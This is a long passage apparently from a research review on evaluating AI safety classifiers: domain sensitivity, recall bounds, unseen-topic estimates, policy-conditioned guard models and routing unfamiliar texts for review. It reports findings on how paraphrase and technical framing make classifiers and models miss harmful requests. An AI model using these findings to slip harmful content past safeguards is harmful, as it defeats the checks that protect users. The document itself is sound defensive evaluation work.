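Domain knowledge also does not make a classifier stricter where mistakes do more harm. ExpGuard missed 14% of the harmful prompts in medicine, compared with 10% in finance and 8% in law. It missed 20% of the harmful responses in medicine, compared with 4% in finance and 7% in law. If mistakes about medicine do the most harm, ExpGuard should miss less there than in the other two domains, but correcting this with a lower threshold for medical texts would again require a domain label.

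## What tests would show domain sensitivity and measure its coverage?

ExpGuard missed more harmful prompts in medicine than in finance or law, but it wasn't necessarily more lenient towards medicine. The medical prompts may just have been harder. Any difference between domains has several possible causes, so a claim that a classifier has become stricter in high-risk domains on its own needs more than a difference. Five findings would support the claim, from weakest to strongest:

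1. The classifier flags a larger share of texts in the high-risk domain.
2. It still does so among texts that are equally likely to be harmful.
3. The difference survives a change of wording and form.
4. It appears in domains that the training data left out.
5. It disappears when researchers remove information about the domain from the text or the activations.

### Why flag rates are weak evidence

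Suppose a classifier flags 12% of medical texts and 3% of cookery texts. If a share $h$ of the texts in a domain is harmful, the flag rate there is

$$F = h \cdot \text{recall} + (1-h) \cdot \text{false positive rate}$$

In an invented example, a classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate on both medical and cookery texts, so it treats the two domains identically. If 11.4% of the medical texts and 1.1% of the cookery texts were harmful, it would still flag about 12% of the medical texts and 3% of the cookery texts.

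Comparing recall and false positive rates separately removes this problem, but higher recall alone doesn't mean a classifier is stricter. Suppose that in cookery, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 2%. If the figures in medicine are 95% and 8%, the classifier flags more of both the harmful and the harmless texts there, as it would with a lower threshold. If they are 95% and 2%, harmful medical texts are probably just easier to recognise.

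This comparison works best with ambiguous texts that people have rated equally likely to be harmful. If scores account for the damage a miss would do, a text with a 5% chance of harm should score higher in a domain where that damage is greater.

### Seven domains and one confounded comparison

Large differences between domains can appear even when every request is harmful. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five language models with requests for help on 20 harmful projects in each of seven domains, making each request three times per model. It measured whether the models complied, not whether a filter would flag the requests, but the results raise the same problems of interpretation.

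| Domain | Complied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 10.0–20.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 15.0–28.7% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 17.7–32.0% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 18.3–32.0% |
| Labour | 49.7% | 41.0–58.3% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 61.7–77.3% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79.7–91.3% |

These requests are all harmful, but not equally so. A model sensitive to stakes should refuse to help with trafficking more often than with citation manipulation, so part of the 71-point range may be appropriate. The models' compliance rate of about 73% on requests for help with surveillance of dissent is harder to defend.

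The main weakness is that the form of the requests changed along with the domain. In requests about surveillance and scientific fraud, users tended to claim an official role and describe an engineering task. In the domains with low compliance, users also claimed a role but named the crime in plain legal terms. Bugaud wrote only one harmful version of each scenario, so the results can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the wording.

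The same problem affects Bugaud's most striking comparison. Within the labour domain, the models never helped with exploiting migrants but helped with monitoring workers 84.4% of the time. He attributes the difference mainly to the technical framing of the monitoring requests, but the subjects also differ, and he notes that trafficking laws apply to the exploitation of migrants while worker surveillance is unregulated. He lists five explanations for the differences between domains, including alarming words and claims of authority, and proposes to test them by substituting synonyms or removing the claimed role.

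Bugaud repeated the experiment with five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. This is closer to a test of filters, because Copilot may add its own. Compliance was much lower, but scientific fraud (16.4% on average) and surveillance (9.4%) again had the highest rates. For one model, GPT-5.2, a content filter rejected so many prompts that some domains had as few as four usable scenarios. A test of the filter should count those rejections by domain instead of dropping them from the sample.

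Gemma 3, one of the five models in the main experiment, graded the answers, and no person checked the grades in either experiment. A second language model's grades for compliance matched Gemma 3's in 95% of a sample of 140 answers, but the two models could make the same mistakes.

### Four versions of each question

To separate domain from form, researchers can write four versions of each question and change one property at a time:

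| | Medicine | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many milligrams of ibuprofen should I take for a headache? | How many grams of flour should I take for a pancake? |
| Instruction | I have a headache and a box of ibuprofen. Tell me the right amount. | I have a frying pan and a box of flour. Tell me the right amount. |

Each row keeps the form and changes the domain, while each column keeps the domain and changes the form. The full test would need many such sets, including sets of harmful requests. In Bugaud's data, differences between scenarios within a domain accounted for 26% of the variation, compared with 36% for differences between domains, so a handful of examples could easily mislead. The flag rates here are invented:

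| What affects the verdict | Medicine, question | Cookery, question | Medicine, instruction | Cookery, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Form | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Domain and form, independently | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Domain, but only in questions | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A purely structural classifier will give the same results for medicine and cookery in this test, even if it flags more medical texts in ordinary use.

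If a classifier is stricter with medical requests only when they are phrased as questions, it has probably learned a form that was common in its medical training data. If domain and form affect the score independently, the classifier is sensitive to the domain, but a user could still lower the score by rewording the request.

A pure domain effect would be the most encouraging result, but a classifier could produce it by matching a list of drug names. The test therefore needs many nouns and some serious questions about cooking, such as the one about beans from a bulging jar. The noun-replacement experiment by Wang, Wei and colleagues covered only three of the four combinations and left out harmful requests in a new form.

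The two verdicts will agree in most pairs, and only the pairs where they differ help detect a domain effect. Suppose a classifier gives different verdicts in 20 of 300 pairs, flagging only the medical version in 15 and only the cookery version in five. If domain made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

### How much does rewording change by itself?

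A classifier may also score two wordings differently because its scores are generally unstable. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase answers without changing their meaning and checked whether six safety classifiers changed their verdicts. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the answers first scored as clearly unsafe, depending on the classifier, but for less than 1% of those first scored as clearly safe.

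The percentages for unsafe answers may rest on very few cases (35.71%, for example, could be 5 out of 14). An answer also counts as unstable if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the chance that a single paraphrase changes it is lower than these percentages. And the small model that wrote the paraphrases also checked that they kept the meaning. Still, the asymmetry matters for safety, because these reversals turn correct flags into misses.

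More unusual styles also caused false alarms. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the larger Granite Guardian model reversed its classification of 19% of clearly safe answers, compared with 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. Each combination in the four-version test therefore needs several paraphrases, and a domain effect should count only if clearly larger than the variation among them.

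A test of whether verdicts stay stable across paraphrases must also report recall, because a classifier that never flags anything is perfectly stable. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's training methods, a classifier learned to give every paraphrase in a group the group's average score. Its verdicts became very stable, apparently because scores drifted towards "safe", and its accuracy fell.

### Taking the domain away

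A classifier may pass the four-version test only because its training data covered medicine, so researchers should repeat the test with a classifier trained without medicine and closely related topics. The gap in Fomin's results between mixed and held-out datasets suggests that the domain effect could shrink considerably in that test.

To find out what causes a domain effect, researchers have to change the classifier's input. They can mask the topic words with Halvani and Graner's method. If the difference between domains remains, it must come from the structure or the unmasked words. If it disappears, the classifier relied on the masked words, but perhaps because they indicate the stakes.

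Activations allow a more precise test, but subtracting each domain's average activations would make the test circular, because a linear probe would then give every domain the same average score regardless of what it had learned.

Researchers could compare medical and cookery texts with equal stakes, find the direction in which their activations differ, and remove only that direction. Ordinary medical texts would still have higher stakes than ordinary cookery texts. If the classifier then no longer treats medicine more strictly, it had been recognising the subject. If it still does, it is probably responding to the stakes, and that would be just as useful and might carry over better to a new domain. Removing random directions, as Fomin did in his experiment on datasets, would show whether any loss of information has the same effect.

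### What an average hides

A clear effect in medicine and cookery says little about other domains. Overall recall is an average of the recall $R_d$ in each domain, weighted by the domain's share $w_d$ of all harmful cases:

$$R = \sum_d w_d R_d$$

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful cases in every domain but one, where it catches 20%. If that domain supplies 1% of harmful cases, overall recall is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 20%, or 94.25%. In a test with 1,000 harmful cases, that 0.75-point drop is about the size of the random error. But about ten of those cases come from the weak domain, and the classifier misses about eight of them, so measuring recall separately for that domain would reveal the failure.

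This is why a label-free classifier still needs domain labels in its evaluation. The labels have to be accurate, especially for rare domains. If a labelling program wrongly assigns 1% of the other harmful cases to the weak domain, about half of the cases with that label don't belong there, and the measured recall is about 57% instead of 20%.

It takes many more cases to show that a classifier works in a domain than to expose a serious failure. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result is roughly $3/n$:

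| Harmful cases tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. For 40 domains, a developer would need 12,000 harmful cases to bound each miss rate at 1%, and even then about two of the 40 bounds could be wrong. Being 95% confident in all 40 would take about 665 cases per domain. Despite its size, GuardSet-X has only about 125 harmful examples per risk category, so even a classifier with no misses would have a bound of about 2.4% in a typical category.

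These calculations assume independent cases, and 300 prompts written from one template provide much less information than 300 independent ones. Bugaud had 300 answers per domain, but they came from three repetitions of 100 combinations of model and scenario. Accounting for this made his intervals about 1.4 times as wide, equivalent to halving the sample. He recommends that developers publish a rate and an interval for every domain instead of a single safety score.

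If a developer collects the harmful test cases from conversations that the classifier flagged, the sample can't include any harmful conversations the classifier missed, so recall will look perfect.

### The chance that the next topic is new

A test can measure recall only in domains that appear in the sample. To estimate how much the sample misses, researchers can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method came out of his code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

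The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next case belongs to an unseen topic. The estimate is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of topics that appear exactly once and $n$ is the number of cases. If 40 topics appear once in 1,000 harmful cases, the chance is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because if we remove a random case from the sample, its topic is new to the remaining 999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 40 cases in 1,000.

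The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on its error that holds with probability $1-\gamma$ for any distribution of topics:

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the worst-case error is about 16 percentage points, so we can guarantee only that the chance of a new topic is below roughly 20%. The error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about 257,000 cases.

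The result also depends on how finely the topics are divided. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that if a method fails to group paraphrases, it finds too many items that appear only once, which inflates the estimate. The same would happen if "heart disease" and "cardiac illness" counted as separate topics.

A topic that appears only once or twice is hardly better tested than an unseen one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to all topics with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Good's method gives the share of future cases from topics that have appeared exactly $r$ times as about $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$. Suppose that among 1,000 examples, 40 topics appear once, 25 appear twice and 15 appear three times. Topics with at most two examples, including unseen topics, would then account for about (40 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 15)/1,000, or 13.5%, of future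 cases.

A new topic is harmless if the classifier handles it correctly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next case reveals a new kind of failure, rather than a new topic. This bound stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it or when testing stops, whereas an ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if the developer keeps testing until the result looks good.

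The method resembles gambling against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least $u$. Each case without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\lambda u$, and each case with one multiplies it by $1-\lambda(1-u)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect a profit, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so reaching that level is good evidence against the claim. With $u = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, reaching it takes about 300 cases in a row without a new kind of failure.

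The full method needs more cases because it splits the money across many bet sizes and starting times. It varies the starting times because testing uncovers most new failures early, and those early failures shouldn't count against the system forever. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard one based on Good–Turing, even when the standard one wasn't adjusted for repeated checks.

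A test of a safety classifier would count each harmful text it missed as a failure, and someone would have to decide whether each miss belongs to a known topic. The cases must also come from the conversations where the classifier will be used, or from a source that differs from them in known ways. A test set built from a developer's list of topics doesn't meet this condition, so its estimate would provide little information about what users will ask.

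Even a correct bound measures only how often failures happen, not how much damage they do. A topic that supplies one in 100,000 harmful cases adds only 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a new failure. But if that topic is a pathogen that could start a pandemic, it may matter more than everything else in the sample.

### Can a classifier tell the training data from the test data?

One check for unfamiliar data needs no domain labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests. To check whether their test prompts differed from the training prompts, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to predict which set the prompt came from.

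| Sets compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the training data | 0.503 |
| Training data and HEx-PHI | 0.964 |
| Training data and SorryBench | 0.978 |
| Training data and AdvBench | 0.998 |

The AUROC was close to 1, which shows that the two sets of test prompts differed clearly but not how they differed. AdvBench prompts are mostly short commands, so the classifier may have recognised their style rather than their subjects. Repeating the comparison with topic words masked would help to separate the effects of style and subject. If the AUROC stayed close to 1, style alone would be enough to tell the sets apart.

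Kumar and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to assign each prompt a harm category. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together made up 14% of training prompts but 39% of test prompts. After standard safety training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in these rare categories and 16.5% in the others. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training data, the rate was 24.2%.

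A category's share of the training data is a poor guide to performance. Prompts about child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training data, yet the models gave no harmful answers to them. Illegal activity made up 26.1%, and the models gave harmful answers to 21.6% of those prompts. These figures concern a model's own refusals, but the comparison would work equally well for a filter's training data. A developer can use it to spot new conversations that look unfamiliar, but needs labelled cases to find out whether the filter fails on them.

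### Certificates for known kinds of harm

Formal verification tries to prove that a classifier flags everything in a defined region, including texts that nobody has tested. *Beyond Red-Teaming* applies it to the last step of a classifier, which works like a linear probe with weights $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$ to the sum. The method records the activations of known harmful prompts and draws a box around them. If the box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in each dimension, the lowest sum anywhere inside it is

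$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

If this sum still gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Here is an example with two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant. If the first activation lies between 1 and 3 for harmful prompts and the second between 0 and 1, these ranges form a box whose lowest weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. That gives a score of 0.73, so the whole box passes at a threshold of 0.5. One more harmful prompt with a first activation of 0 could widen the box, lower the minimum sum to −1 and reduce the score to 0.27, which would make the box fail.

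The researchers tested classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using boxes that enclosed 10,000 toxic texts. Every set of boxes contained at least one point that the classifier wouldn't flag. Such a point needn't correspond to any real text, because a box also encloses empty space. But some of the known harmful texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box around a text that the classifier misses always fails the test, so counting the misses would have revealed the same problem.

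The low scores also show the limits of small tests. One of the two thresholds was low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a test set, but each classifier missed some of the 10,000. Catching all 100 rules out only miss rates above about 3%.

A second method describes the harmful activations with one or more bell-shaped distributions and calculates how much of them lies above the threshold. These are the results at the threshold that best balanced recall and false alarms:

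| Classifier | Harmful test texts caught | Modelled harmful activations caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |

*Beyond Red-Teaming* treats the lower figures for BERT and Llama as gaps that ordinary tests overlook. The figures could also be lower because the bell curves fit the activations poorly. Comparing the modelled share with the share of the 10,000 texts that each classifier actually flags would help distinguish between these explanations.

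Neither method can certify a domain absent from its data. All the boxes and curves came from toxic texts, so they provide no evidence about weapons, privacy or self-harm, as the researchers acknowledge. Even for toxicity, the single box for Llama contained only 23% of new harmful texts, so most would have had no certificate even if the box had passed. The proof also covers only the final step, and a new text may produce activations outside the region.

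### New models need new tests

A classifier that reads responses can lose a signal when the model it guards changes its style. Hedging could help a structural classifier to tell a drug dose from a recipe, for example, but it varies between models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted how many answers stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice:

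| Release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

A classifier that had learned to recognise risky medical exchanges by these disclaimers would have lost nearly all of those cues within three years. Even in 2022, the disclaimers would have helped it little with drug doses, because they appeared in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and interactions.

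The trend is less certain than it appears in the table. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later averages combine models from different companies. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be the more common form of caution.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did count how often models recommend seeing a professional. The researchers sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers included that recommendation. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test of medical questions, but 89% of its answers here contained an explicit or urgent referral. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions, so the strength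 of a referral might indicate the stakes better than a disclaimer does.

Results also depend on the type of input. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of newer models' answers to written questions about back pain, but in only 28% of their answers about images. ChatGPT 5's rate fell from 100% for written questions to 0% for images. Yet in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the older GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. So a developer can't assume that a figure from one test holds for another model, or even for the same model with different prompts.

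With each new version of the guarded model, the developer should generate new answers to the same test prompts and run the unchanged classifier on them. If recall falls in medicine but not elsewhere, the classifier probably relied on something in the old model's medical answers. A probe needs a new test even if the answers look the same, because the activations it reads may have changed.

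## What can be done about cases outside the training data?

When a test shows that a classifier fails in a new domain, its developer can collect examples and retrain it, but by then the classifier may already have let harmful requests through. Before anyone has examples from that domain, the developer can write rules that the classifier reads along with each text, send unfamiliar texts for closer checking, or train the classifier on more varied data.

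### Rules that the classifier reads

If a bank's classifier takes a written policy as input, the bank could add a rule on insider trading and enforce it the same day. But this works only if the classifier applies the rules in that policy rather than ones it memorised in training.

Liu and colleagues tested five classifiers that take a policy as input. One test set was AEGIS2.0, whose harm categories resemble those the classifiers already knew. The other was FinancialRisk, 2,333 prompts with eight categories of risk in finance. Each classifier received the policy that belonged to the test set, and so did the general-purpose language model that it was paired with for comparison. These are the F1 scores:

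| Model family | Classifier, familiar policy | Classifier, finance policy | General model, familiar policy | General model, finance policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Granite, 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In finance, four of the five classifiers did worse than the general models. The larger Llama classifier had about the same precision as its counterpart (80% and 79%) but caught 55% of the violations, compared with 83%, so a different threshold wouldn't close the gap. This is probably because ordinary training never changes the policy. If every example comes with the same categories, a classifier can ignore the policy text and still get the right answers.

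### Training on rules that change

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policy during training. They took 24,096 prompts from AEGIS2.0 and added a second copy of each with an altered policy. In 16,344 of the copies, they deleted one to five categories at random and renumbered the rest. They always kept at least one category that each harmful prompt violated. In the other 7,752, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote a rule or added a category so that a harmless prompt became a violation. For example, asking whether people may eat any animal is harmless under the original policy but violates a new category on the ethical treatment of animals.

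The table shows how Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters did on FinancialRisk after different kinds of training:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| AEGIS2.0, every prompt twice | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| With deleted categories | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With edited rules | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

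Repeating the same prompts didn't help, so the gain came from the changes to the policy. With edited rules alone, the classifier flagged far too much, possibly because it had learned another shortcut. The edits only ever turn harmless prompts into violations, so a classifier could learn that an unfamiliar policy means "unsafe". Deleting categories adds harmless prompts with altered policies, so that shortcut no longer works.

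The small classifier scored an F1 of 0.83, which matched the 8-billion-parameter Granite classifier and clearly beat the larger Llama and Gemma classifiers. It also slightly beat the general 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had no safety training of this kind. The gain was less impressive for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where ordinary training lowered F1 from 0.81 to 0.75 and varied policies only brought it back to 0.80.

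Liu and colleagues used 800 other FinancialRisk prompts as validation data while developing the classifier, so finance was not a completely unseen domain in this test. The small classifier missed about half of the prompts on disclosing confidential information, compared with 7% of those on personal data, a category that AEGIS2.0 also covers. It caught 99% of the prompts in a medical test set, but this is little evidence of how well it handles medicine, because all of those prompts were unsafe and the untrained model caught 95%.

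### Telling a category from its neighbour

A classifier can also read a policy one question at a time. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a classifier with 3 billion parameters that receives a text and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" The score compares the model's raw values $z$ for the answers "yes" and "no":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

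A lazy classifier could answer "yes" whenever a text is harmful in any way. To prevent this, the training data pair the same harmful text with several questions, only some of which deserve a "yes". The test keeps the question and changes the text. A language model turned a harmless question about controlling gravity with the mind into one text about physical violence and another about kidnapping. Shieldstral then had to say whether each text described deliberate physical harm. (The correct answer for kidnapping is "no", which some people would dispute.)

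Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% across 52 such categories. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard reached 94.1%, but it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, while Shieldstral produces a single token.

F1 is hard to interpret here because "yes" is so often correct. On a separate validation set, a model that always answered "no" was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for the other 62.2%. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 76.7%. The share of wrong "yes" answers follows from the published precision and recall:

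| Version | F1 | Recall | Wrong "yes" answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data only | 61.1% | 46.0% | 8% |
| With rewritten texts added | 84.4% | 95.0% | 50% |
| Final version, merged from three models | 88.7% | 85.7% | 12% |

The rewritten texts raised F1 by 23 points, but the classifier then labelled half of the texts from neighbouring categories as positive. Only the final version told these categories apart reasonably well.

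The test covers redrawn categories more than new subjects. Calvi and colleagues designed its categories independently of the training ones, but by their count, 10 of the 12 main groups have a loose counterpart in the training data, and their comparison lists some training coverage for the other two. A written question also can't help much if the classifier handles the text itself poorly. For example, Shieldstral's F1 on prompts was 91.4% in English but 55.5% in Indonesian.

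### Does the rule change the verdict?

The most direct check is to delete the rule that a text violates and run the classifier again. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) did this in *LPG*, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict for 82% of the texts when it reasoned first and 64% when it didn't. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier made for custom policies, gave it for only 36%.

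These figures may include violations that a model had missed all along, which would make plain Qwen3-4B look better than it is, since its F1 was only 27%. But DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen had similar F1 scores (57% and 55%), so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order doesn't affect what they forbid.

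Newer training data are designed to prevent this. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses policies of 1 to 100 rules and includes pairs of examples in which changing a rule reverses the verdict.

Long policies remain difficult even for large models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each for 1,000 conversations in 10 domains, and asked models to list every rule that a conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems tested, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

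A safety classifier usually has an easier task, because it can miss one of three violated rules and still block the text. Real policies for new domains also rarely consist of invented concepts. But the last result suggests that describing a truly new danger may not be enough to cover it, since the description will contain ideas that weren't in the classifier's training data.

### Is a written policy a domain label?

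A classifier that receives the same policy with every text still works without domain labels. But the policy's writers must think of finance before they can add a rule on insider trading. People still have to list the domains, but they do so in the policy, which is much easier to extend than the training data.

An operator with one policy for medicine and another for cookery does need a person or a domain classifier to choose between them for each text. Shieldstral's input has a field for instructions on how strict to be. Its developers set this field separately for each training dataset, so using it to treat domains differently would require the same choice. An operator could instead write a single policy that treats domains differently, for instance by asking for extra caution about doses of medicine. It is an open question whether classifiers would follow such an instruction, since the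 tests here measure which rules a text violates and not how cautious the classifier is in a given domain.

Rules can also describe effects instead of subjects. "Flag any question where a wrong answer could kill someone" names no domain and would cover the case of the children on the pond ice. The classifier would have to work out the danger, which is much harder than matching a request to a named subject.

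### Sending unfamiliar texts for a closer look

A second approach converts each text into an embedding and measures the distance to the nearest known example. If the distance is above a limit, the system sends the text to a person or a stronger model instead of judging it.

*Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to keep chatbots to their subject. The simplest version classifies a new question by a vote among the known questions within a fixed radius. If there are none, the question counts as out-of-domain. Other versions train a small classifier on the embeddings. On four datasets covering 16 domains, the best version for each dataset was right between 93.5% and 98.5% of the time. But the out-of-domain questions came from the other domains in both training and testing, so the training data already included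 examples of the kinds of out-of-domain questions used in the tests.

Questions from real users were much harder to classify. People from the forum 4chan had attacked a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot, and the researchers labelled 201 of their questions by hand. The trained classifiers were right on only 51% to 62% of them. Two of the radius methods reached 76.6%, but they found no neighbours for any question and so rejected them all, which means their score was just the share of questions that should have been rejected.

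In another test, the researchers used 150 ordinary vaccine questions and 150 questions from 4chan. Their detector wrongly flagged 16 of the ordinary questions and caught 48 (32%) of the 4chan questions. GPT-4o caught 89 but wrongly flagged 24. The detector's true recall may be somewhat higher, because the 4chan questions were a random sample and some were probably about vaccines, so it was right not to flag them. About 23% of the questions in the hand-labelled set were about vaccines.

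### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat malicious questions as a subset of out-of-domain ones. For a vaccine chatbot, four invented questions show why this doesn't work:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | How long does a vaccine protect me? | How do I forge a vaccination certificate? |
| Unfamiliar subject | Who won the 1966 World Cup? | How can I poison my neighbour's dog? |

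A detector of unfamiliar subjects would flag both questions in the second row and neither in the first, so it would block the football fan's question and allow the forger's.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being far from the training examples and coming from a different source are separate properties, and that confusing them causes errors which larger models and more data don't remove. They make the same objection to methods that rely on a classifier's uncertainty, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar borderline case and confident about something it has never seen.

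### How much there is to review

The workload depends mostly on the false positive rate, because familiar texts are so common. The number to review follows from the formula for the flag rate, with unfamiliar texts in place of harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts a day, 1,000 of them are unfamiliar, and 10 of those are dangerous (these numbers are invented). The detector for the vaccine chatbot had a false positive rate of 10.7% and a recall of 32%. At two minutes per review, this is the daily load if recall stays the same:

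| False positive rate | Texts to review | Hours of work | Reviews per dangerous text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 10,880 | 363 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 44 | 409 |
| 0.1% | 419 | 14 | 131 |
| 0% | 320 | 11 | 100 |

In the first row, about 45 people would have to work eight hours a day to find three of the ten dangerous texts. The other rows are optimistic, because lowering the false positive rate would normally reduce recall too. Even if the detector never flagged a familiar text, people would have to review 100 texts for each dangerous one they found, because 99 in 100 unfamiliar texts are harmless.

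An automatic second check, as in the systems that combine a probe with a larger model, would cost less than human review. An operator could also lower the classifier's threshold only for unfamiliar texts. A text on a new subject would then pass if it had no other warning sign, but not if it were slightly suspicious.

### More varied training data

Developers can widen the training data by adding subjects, as Choi and colleagues did with finance, medicine and law, or by adding a few examples from the setting where the classifier will be used. They can also include examples of the same harm in different settings. For example, a request to leak private data might appear as a question, in a long conversation, or in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools.

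Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs, and kept the original prompts and answers alongside them. They then continued training a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. Part of the training makes the classifier's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats.

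Another part corrects the classifier's confidence. If $c$ is its confidence in one version of a case and $r$ is the average probability it gives the right label in the other versions, the penalty is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{over}} \max(0,\, c - r)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}} \max(0,\, r - c)^2$$

with a larger weight $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ for overconfidence. A classifier that is sure about a prompt but wrong about the same request in an agent's log therefore learns to be less sure.

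Three benchmarks tested it on formats or policies that the training data lacked. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy:

| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents under written policies) | 4.3 | 64.8 | 41.4 | 10.0 |
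| DynaBench (conversations under custom policies) | 56.7 | 74.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 |

The original classifier missed nearly all violations in the first two. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) similarly reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labeled agent logs with clear policy violations as safe. Most of the improvement came from the new data. Ordinary training on it raised average F1 by 32 points, and the two extra parts of the training added another 13.

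Better confidence scores also make it easier to decide what to review. Pham and colleagues let the classifier decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest for review. With the confidence penalty, 22% to 27% of cases were sent for review, compared with 58% to 66% without it. A quarter of traffic would still be far too much for human reviewers, though ordinary conversations are probably easier to classify than these benchmarks.

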